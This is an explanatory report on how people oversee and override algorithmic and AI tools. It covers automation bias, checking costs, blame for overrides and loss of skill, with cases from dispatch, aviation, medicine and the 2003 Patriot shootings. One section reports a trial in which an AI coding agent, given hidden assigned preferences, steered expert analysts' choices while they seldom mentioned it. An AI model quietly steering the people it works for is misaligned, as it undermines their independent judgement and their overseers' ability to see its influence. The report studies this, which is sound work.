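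When the mark was too harsh and was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one. Attributing it to an AI instead widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, and by 0.20 points before adjustment. When the mark was too lenient, the attribution made no significant difference.

Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers defer more to an AI when it is harsh. The experiment supports this, but attributing the suggested mark to an AI rather than a colleague had a small effect compared with the errors that teachers left uncorrected in both cases. The suggested mark was 3 points off, and teachers who believed it came from a colleague still ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark when the suggestion was too harsh and 1.93 points when it was too lenient. Seeing a wrong mark may have mattered more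 than its source, but the experiment had no group without a suggested mark to confirm this.

In both Greece and Allegheny County, how well people corrected an error depended on its direction. An organisation that checks only how often its operators catch errors overall could therefore miss that they are worse at catching errors in one direction. For example, dispatchers might reliably notice when a tool sends too few ambulances to a district but seldom notice when it sends too many.

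### Finding out whether overrides work

Operators often can't learn which of their overrides help because they don't find out what happened afterwards. If social workers decide not to visit a family, their agency may never learn whether the child was in danger. Grimon and Mills had to link the agency's files to hospital records to find out. Practice with quick feedback may be more useful. The quiz teams, who could see their score as they played, gave wrong answers 28% of the time in early rounds and 18% in later ones, although they were also getting to know their AI teammates.

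It is easier to measure whether people improve on a tool's suggestions in an ambulance service than in a child-protection agency, because calls come in from every district whichever plan the dispatcher chose. Every evening, the service can compare the tool's forecast and the dispatcher's with the actual calls and see whether the dispatcher's changes brought the plan closer to what the city needed. Police patrols are harder to judge because officers record more offences where they are sent.

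Even good records can be hard to interpret if operators and the tool have different aims. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, by Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, evaluated two algorithms that predicted where inspectors would find violations. Both predicted well, but inspectors often overrode them, partly to serve other goals of their department. Judging the overrides by violations alone would be unfair, but Kim and colleagues found that they did not substantially improve results on those other goals either.

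### Letting the better tool decide

If a tool is more accurate than its operator, and combining the two usually reduces that accuracy, it seems that the tool should decide alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 support this on average, as do the results for nine in ten bail judges. An organisation that keeps an operator in the loop despite this evidence needs a better reason than the hope that operator and tool will do better together.

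One reply is that the tool may accurately predict something other than what the operator has to decide. The score in Grimon and Mills's experiment predicted which children would go into foster care, whereas the workers had to decide which children a visit would help. A child at high risk may gain nothing from one more investigation. Similarly, a patrol does not always prevent the most crime where a tool predicts the most. Fairness may also matter. In a later study of a child-welfare tool, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller when workers decided with the algorithm's help than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

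Organisations can also misjudge whether the operator or the tool performs better. Peru's environmental enforcement agency expected an optimiser to assign legal cases to its analysts more productively than managers did. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the rate was about 5 percentage points lower when the optimiser did. The optimiser had also drawn up lists for 34 people the agency had not yet hired. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and they knew things about their staff that were not in the agency's data.

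The optimiser also evened out workloads, which may account for part of the loss, and the experiment did not test letting managers override its assignments. Using the same software to suggest completion dates to analysts raised the share of cases finished on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly for cases that managers had assigned.

Taking decisions away from operators can also change what they know. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show in a mathematical model that an organisation may want to leave authority with a person to give them a reason to gather information. A dispatcher who cannot change the plan has little reason to telephone the festival's organisers. Measuring operators' private information after they lose authority would then understate how valuable it was before.

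These replies do not justify every override. If an organisation has the right objective, good records of outcomes, and evidence that a certain kind of override does harm, it should let the tool make those decisions. Zalando could do this by blocking the overrides that its forecasts ranked lowest and letting managers make the rest.

An ambulance service would have to be more careful about copying that filter, because the filter judges each override by the tool's own forecast. The tool has no data on the festival, so it would rate the dispatcher's decision to send more ambulances to the South as a mistake.

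## Why operators follow wrong suggestions

The dispatcher changed the tool's plan because they knew about the festival. Operators often have similar information available but approve the plan anyway.

Suppose the dispatcher has an unread email about the festival. If they approve 4, 2 and 2 without opening it, they make a *commission error*, acting on a wrong suggestion. The tool may also be meant to warn of road closures. If it doesn't warn about the closed roads around the festival, and the dispatcher therefore never checks the traffic map, they make an *omission error*, missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

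Researchers who studied airline pilots in the 1990s traced both errors to automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it in 1998 as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching vigilantly for information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) points out that the term applies only if evidence against the tool was available, so a dispatcher who could not have learned of the festival was unlucky rather than biased. The paper also excludes errors by operators whose workload left no time to check.

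In an early simulator study, 75% of pilots using an automated checklist followed its wrong advice to shut down an engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes later trials in which pilots on a simulated flight received a false message about an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

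### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who faced the same events without one. Skitka gives the method and the counts in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events in all. For half of the students, an aid on the screen announced events and recommended the response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

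The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, and for another six it recommended something that the map or gauges contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |

The students without the aid faced the same six unprompted events and missed only 3% of them, so the events were not hard to notice. Skitka counted an event as missed only if a student did not respond at all, so pressing the wrong button counted as noticing it. This probably explains why the unaided students missed so few of these events but failed to respond correctly to 18% of the ordinary ones.

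The aid improved performance overall, which people who cite the error rates often leave out. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 faulty ones. If they had kept responding the same way, the aid would have lowered their overall performance once more than about one event in five was faulty.

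On average, the students underrated the aid. Its recommendations were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 82%. They followed most of its wrong recommendations even though they expected it to be wrong nearly one time in five and had reliable gauges on the same screen.

When Skitka compared individual students, their beliefs about the aid did relate to their errors. The more often students thought the aid gave wrong recommendations, the fewer errors they made. Students who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors, and this agreement had a correlation of 0.44 with omission errors and 0.66 with commission errors. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so heavy reliance on the aid may have shaped their answers.

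Skitka suspected that people slack off when they share a task with a computer, much as they do in a group. A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors. Pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind than students working alone.

### Complacency and attention

*Complacency* means monitoring an automated process too little because it seems to be working. For example, a dispatcher whose screen normally updates ambulance locations automatically may stop comparing it with radio reports, and so not notice when the feed freezes. Automation bias affects the operator's decision rather than their monitoring, as when a dispatcher approves an allocation without checking it.

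Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to whatever seems reliable. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages the operator to give it even less. On this account, experts are vulnerable too, since they also have to divide their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias tends to be stronger when a tool recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. This is a concern for deployment suggestions, which are specific by design.

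Competition between tasks cannot be the whole explanation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even among people with only one task. The difficulty of verifying the tool's output mattered more. Reading an electrocardiogram or working out whether to move a city's ambulances can take all of an operator's attention, even when there is nothing else to do.

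### Weak and strong automation bias

Attention explains why a dispatcher might never open the email about the festival, but it is less helpful in explaining why a dispatcher who reads the email still approves the tool's plan, perhaps assuming that the tool has already allowed for the festival. Jovchevski and colleagues call the failure to consult available evidence *weak* automation bias, and regard it as a kind of negligence. In the *strong* form, the operator is aware of the evidence and follows the tool despite it, which they regard as deference to the tool's authority.

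The two forms need different remedies. A dispatcher who has not read the email needs it to appear where they will see it, or a quicker way to check. One who has already read it would gain little from seeing it again, and needs a reason to give it more weight than the tool's plan, such as a note that the tool has no data on festivals.

The final decision is the same in both forms, because both dispatchers send 4, 2 and 2. Skitka tried to separate the two forms by making sure people had the contrary evidence. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an aircraft and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how often the computer and the gauges were right.

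The students' average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, given a similar story about a car, averaged −0.01. Skitka concluded that the commission errors in the simulated flights came from failing to check the gauges, not from checking them and then discounting what they showed.

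This is evidence for the weak form, but the test made the strong form unusually easy to resist. The students had no joystick to operate, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was. Dispatchers seldom know how reliable an email about a festival is compared with their tool. The averages also hide differences between people. In the aircraft story, individual scores clustered on either side of zero, so some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

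Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether an error was automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The operators followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong, which seems to fit the strong form of automation bias. However, a crew that believes a missile is approaching has very little time to resolve a doubt, and the definition excludes errors forced by lack of time.

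### What a check is worth

Checking every suggestion would prevent weak automation bias, but checking takes time, and most of that time goes on suggestions that turn out to be right. A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss from the error > cost of the check.

Suppose the tool's plan is wrong 2% of the time, a check catches half of the errors, and each wrong plan adds 300 minutes to the crews' driving. A check then saves the crews an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 minutes. If it takes the dispatcher 2 minutes, the average net saving is 1 minute. But a dispatcher who believes that the tool is wrong only 1% of the time will expect a check to save only 1.5 minutes and will skip it.

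A dispatcher can form that belief without being careless. Suppose they start with the right figure, because the supplier reported 1 error in the last 50 suggestions. They check each new suggestion and add it to the tally as correct unless they find a mistake. After 25 suggestions without finding a mistake, their tally is 1 error in 75, and a check seems to be worth exactly the 2 minutes it takes. After 50, the tally is 1 in 100, or 1%.

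A dispatcher has a 78% chance of finding no errors in the first 25 suggestions, because a check catches only half of the errors and so finds one in about 1% of suggestions. Even if the dispatcher keeps a tally for years, it will settle at 1%, half the true error rate, because it leaves out every error that the checks missed. A dispatcher who takes 1% as the tool's error rate, and halves it to allow for the errors a check would miss, will underestimate how often a check finds an error, because the 1% already excludes the missed ones.

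Once operators stop checking a tool's suggestions, they find no errors unless they learn of the consequences in some other way, so the tool looks more reliable than it did when they were checking.

Errors are also usually spread unevenly, because a brittle tool makes most of them in unusual situations. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 suggestions are for unusual evenings, and that those 50 include 15 of the tool's 20 errors. A check is then worth about 0.8 minutes on an ordinary evening and 45 minutes on an unusual one.

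| Suggestions checked | Minutes spent | Errors caught, on average | Minutes saved | Net gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Only the 50 for unusual evenings | 100 | 7.5 | 2,250 | 2,150 |

The dispatcher does better by checking only the suggestions for unusual evenings than by checking every suggestion. But a dispatcher who gets used to not checking on ordinary evenings may also fail to check on the evening of the festival. A hundred good suggestions for ordinary evenings are little evidence that the system's suggestion for a festival will be good, just as two good routes were little evidence about the airline pilots' third flight, when storms were growing.

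Checks may also catch fewer errors on unusual evenings, when the dispatcher has less experience to go on. But even a check that caught only a tenth of the errors would be worth 9 minutes. The dispatcher still needs some way to recognise that an evening is unusual, and a tool with no data on festivals cannot provide one.

The calculation also holds only if the person checking cares about the whole loss. The dispatcher spends the 2 minutes, but crews and patients bear most of the harm from a bad plan. A dispatcher who valued the crews' time half as much as their own would skip the check even if they knew the true error rate. Something similar may have happened in the simulated flights. The students expected the aid to be wrong often enough that glancing at the gauges was worthwhile, but they took part for course credit and no real aircraft was at risk.

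### The effort of correcting an error

Rejecting a suggestion may take more work than accepting it. A dispatcher who rejects 4, 2 and 2 has to come up with another plan, whereas accepting it takes one click. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work discourages people from reporting errors. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had to enter the correct value whenever they said the figure was wrong.

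Participants who had to enter a value flagged fewer figures as wrong and missed more of the real errors. They were still slightly more accurate overall, at 68% compared with 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared but the fall in corrections remained.

Accuracy weights missed errors and false alarms equally, which would be a mistake in most deployments. If a missed error loses 300 minutes and a false alarm loses 5, an organisation should not accept more missed errors in exchange for a similar fall in false alarms. Replacing an ambulance plan is also much more work than copying a number from a table, so the effect on dispatchers could be larger.

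The experiment also varied two other factors that affect the value of checking. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, which should have changed how often participants expected errors later, but it made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Some participants could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which should have made errors matter more to them, but this made no meaningful difference either.

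These results count against the idea that people weigh the value of each check, but they do not rule it out. Three figures are few compared with months of good suggestions, and the bonus was only £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

In some cases, trying harder would not have helped participants catch the AI's errors. They caught 82% of errors where the AI's figure contained a typing mistake or an invented number, and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. An organisation that tests its operators with obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate how many of the tool's subtler ones they catch.

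Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among participants surveyed about AI a week earlier, the more sceptical missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. However, more than half of the AI's last seven figures were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, they might do worse than people who accept everything.

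### Physicians and wrong advice

Wrong advice can mislead even doctors, who have much more at stake than people checking emissions tables and have training that should help them spot it. *Automation bias*, a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found that wrong advice from a clinical decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong without the system would get about 25 wrong with its bad advice.

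The systems in that review are old now, but later research, which Romeo and Conti summarise, has broadly supported its list of what makes automation bias worse. The list includes trust in the system, heavy workload and time pressure. Confidence in one's own decision reduces reliance on the system. Experience may help, but not reliably. In one study of mammograms, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's wrong advice, whereas Mosier and colleagues had found more omission errors among experienced pilots.

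Doctors who have taken a course on AI can still follow wrong suggestions, too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an AI's output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

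*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead, and cited the result of a test that did not appear in the case.

Physicians offered the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered accurate ones averaged 84.9%. The scores cover all six cases. If the whole 11.6-point gap came from the three cases with errors, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, the source of the recommendations.

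Part of the 11.6-point gap could come from the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice, because the comparison group received good advice and no group worked without AI. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it.

In a 2023 American study that Bihorac also describes, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided.

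### Evidence that seems to confirm the tool

Physicians in these studies had to notice an error within a single case. Over many cases, they might learn from the results that a tool is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

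The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the treatment was for each group, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

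| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective treatment: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless treatment: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed the treatment worked better for the group the AI had favoured. In the first experiment, their view of the AI's reliability did not significantly affect how often they gave the treatment.

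The first experiment also shows how following a wrong suggestion can produce evidence in its favour. Because physicians treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 labelled less sensitive. A physician who remembered only which group did better would have concluded that the AI was right. To detect the error, physicians had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, or untreated with untreated, but on average they had left only three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

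That cannot explain the second experiment, in which about 21 of 30 patients in each group would have recovered regardless of treatment. But the physicians saw recovery follow treatment about twice as often among patients labelled highly sensitive. People tend to overestimate a treatment's effect when they often see recovery follow it, even if recovery is just as common without the treatment.

The AI did not cause all of this. The average ratings for the favoured group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in each experiment. Some physicians may have rated the treatment by that figure and ignored the untreated patients, a mistake people also make without an AI. The effect of the labels is the gap between the two groups, about 19 points in one experiment and 20 in the other. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among the public.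 Neither new experiment included labels from a human expert, so the physicians might have deferred to those just as much.

The results do not clearly match either the weak or the strong form of automation bias. The physicians saw every recovery, so they consulted the evidence, but they may never have realised that it contradicted the labels. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the invented disease and doctors normally have good grounds for following established classifications. This justifies the physicians' early decisions better than the ratings they gave after seeing 60 patients.

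To test the labels, a physician would have had to act against them by treating more of the patients labelled less sensitive and fewer of the others. This would have harmed no one because the patients were fictitious, but a police commander who doubts a tool's suggestions would have to test them by sending real patrols to places it did not suggest.

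## When the operator defers entirely

*Full deference* is a lasting state in which the operator formally decides but the outcome is whatever the tool suggested. It differs from a single mistake, such as a dispatcher approving 4, 2 and 2 on the night of the festival, because that dispatcher may well question the tool's plan the next night. An operator who defers entirely has stopped forming a plan, and so has nothing to compare or merge with the suggestion. Nobody can calculate the weight of advice either, because the formula needs a first estimate from the operator.

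A single approval does not show whether an operator is deferring entirely. Suppose two dispatchers both approve 4, 2 and 2, but one worked out the same plan beforehand and the other approves whatever appears. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each would have done if the screen had shown 2, 4 and 2. The first would have objected, and the second would have approved that too.

An operator who defers entirely gets exactly the tool's results, so complementarity is impossible and any information that only the operator has goes unused. If the operator knows nothing useful that the tool lacks, accepting every suggestion is the most accurate policy. Even then, the organisation is paying for a check that does not happen, and may be relying on it to catch the tool's rare failures.

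### An agent whose preferences came from a coin flip

The clearest evidence on how far experts defer comes from a randomised trial that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. According to its summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, the trial tested the assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial itself in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

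Fifty analysts experienced in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Their client was an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had enrolled in a subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3% to 4% to be worth extending, but the board had not defined productivity.

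The analysts had to make four decisions on the way to a recommendation. Both options were defensible each time.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
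| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By how much each farm produces |

Each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial. The threshold was 3% to 4%, so these choices could easily determine the answer to the board's question.

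For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. A fifth coin flip determined which final recommendation it would favour. The analysts did not know the agent had an assigned preference.

Experiments on over-reliance count how often people follow wrong advice, so they need questions with a right answer. The coin flip made it possible to detect deference without a right answer, because it was unrelated to the data, the analyst's training or the merits of either option. If the analysts had decided for themselves, those whose agent favoured yield per hectare would have chosen that measure about as often as those whose agent favoured the alternative. Any gap between the two groups larger than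 chance would produce had to come from the agent.

Watching analysts work with an ordinary agent would not have shown whether they were deferring to it. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An analyst who agreed with it might have found the same reasons convincing.

The gap between the groups was 72 percentage points. With two options and a fair coin, that is the same finding as the trial's headline figure, that analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time:

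share who followed = 50% + half of the gap = 50% + 36% = 86%.

The gap is easier to interpret than the headline figure. If no analyst chose an option merely to oppose the agent, the agent's preference determined 72% of the decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whatever the agent preferred, and in half of those the coin happened to favour the option they chose.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, adds that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of decisions. The decisions closest to full deference were the 39% in which the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

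The other decisions are harder to classify. An analyst who accepts a good argument for yield per hectare has exercised some judgement, and accepting it was not an error, since both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. A colleague who argued for only one option might have had a similar effect, but the trial did not test this.

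### The recommendation and the analysts' explanations

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. The agent may still have affected the recommendation. With one recommendation per analyst, a trial of 50 people could easily miss an effect of that size, and the agent had also influenced the choices that led up to it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four earlier coin flips to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

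An unplanned analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on its exact figure, but the mechanism is easy to follow. If an analyst's choices of measure and method produce a gain of 6%, the analyst will recommend extending the service, even if they ignore the agent's advice about the recommendation. Earlier steps may therefore leave nothing to decide for a human who approves only the last one.

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick reports that analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

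An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally talk about yield per hectare, and may leave out the agent without meaning to conceal it. But a manager who reads that explanation can't tell whether the analyst thought of the reasons or repeated the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The problem is older than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied it, whereas the students admitted it.

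The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the agent had instructions to take a side. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. More experience, education or self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out moderate differences between these groups. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

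### Fewer flaws, but a poor comparison

The analysts may have had good reason to rely on the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese account, reports serious flaws in method or code in 6% of analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. The median analysis took 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it.

The comparison group had only 11 people, so the percentages correspond to 3 flawed analyses out of 50 and 6 out of 11. That difference is too large to put down to chance. However, 新智元 says that these 11 chose to work without AI, so the groups were not randomly assigned. People who decline an agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, habits or how well they know the software. The figures are consistent with the agent preventing flaws, but they don't establish that it did.

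Even if it did, the benefit would not offset the deference, because the two concern different parts of the work. An agent that writes correct code spares the analyst real errors, but when two measures are both defensible, choosing either one is not an error. A reviewer could therefore check the analysis line by line and approve it without learning that a coin flip had settled most of its choices.

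Where a task does have wrong answers, expertise seems to help more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often accepted completing less of the test so they could break the task down and examine the agent's output. With only 20 participants, this evidence is suggestive at best.

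Deference also causes a problem that no single user can see. If many teams use a model with the same default preferences, their analyses will tend to agree, and IT之家 reports the researchers' warning about false consensus. If a board commissioned five separate studies that all relied on such a model, it might take their agreement as strong confirmation even though the studies were not really independent.

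### Workload

The analysts made five decisions in an hour. Operators who approve many more than that have less time to judge each one. Suppose a tool proposes a redeployment of ambulances every two minutes through an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes two minutes. The 240 checks would fill the entire shift, leaving no time for calls, crews or breaks. Even a conscientious dispatcher would have to approve most suggestions unread because of the pace someone else set.

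AI agents create the same problem when they repeatedly stop to ask for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users must also pursue their own goal while judging whether the agent's next step is safe and keeping track of a plan that may have changed since they last looked. Experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they replace the operator's judgement with the agent's own account of what it is doing.

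### Blame for overriding

An operator who has time to form a view may still keep quiet if disagreement carries more personal risk than agreement. Suppose a dispatcher can expect four times as much blame for a bad override as for approving a bad suggestion, since in the second case they can point to the tool. Let q be the chance that the suggestion is wrong and the dispatcher's alternative is right, and suppose that otherwise the suggestion is right. The dispatcher minimises expected blame by overriding only if

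4 × (1 − q) < 1 × q, which means q > 80%.

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the ambulance service would want an override whenever q exceeds 50%. But a dispatcher who is 70% sure that the tool has missed a festival will approve its plan anyway. If this happens every evening, the dispatcher has little reason to keep forming an independent judgement.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such asymmetries exist in medicine. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment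 had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors less liable if they had accepted an AI's advice to give the standard treatment than if they had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give an unusual treatment, and giving the standard one instead, did not similarly reduce perceived liability.

These participants read short descriptions and did not sit through a trial, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often courts would find against a doctor. Participants also placed some blame on people who followed bad advice. But believing that it is dangerous to override the system would be enough to discourage doctors from doing so, even if they had never lost a case.

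Whole organisations can treat a system's output as beyond dispute. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system was not AI, and the sub-postmasters were not operators approving its suggestions, but anyone working there could see that a person whose account contradicted the computer's records might be prosecuted.

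### Loss of skill

Operators who always defer to a system can eventually lose the ability to do anything else. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they are needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, and that overseeing an agent weakens the skills needed to oversee it.

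Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. The drop is worrying, but the study was observational, and patients, workloads or the choice of when to use the AI may also have changed, which could explain part of it.

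Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or deciding which navigational step came next. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks. If dispatchers are similar, they may stay quick with the radio and software long after they lose the ability to plan a city's cover. The mind-wandering result also suggests that a dispatcher who closely follows how the tool reaches its suggestions may keep more of that ability than one who clicks through them.

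The evidence on AI agents is thinner and relies more on interviews and self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who had become "cognitively distant" from code they had to review, and who found even simple problems hard to fix. They add that people who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skill. An organisation would not notice this as a decline, because its experienced dispatchers would retire and be replaced by people who had never planned an evening without help.

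Losing skill also makes deference more reasonable for the operator. A dispatcher who no longer plans well is less likely to catch an error, and so gains little by checking. Skilled operators have more to lose by deferring. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

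### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot batteries fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. In the first of the two Patriot friendly-fire shootings during the invasion of Iraq, on 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning to base. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, flying towards the battery. The crew checked for the signal that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves, received none, and fired, killing both airmen.

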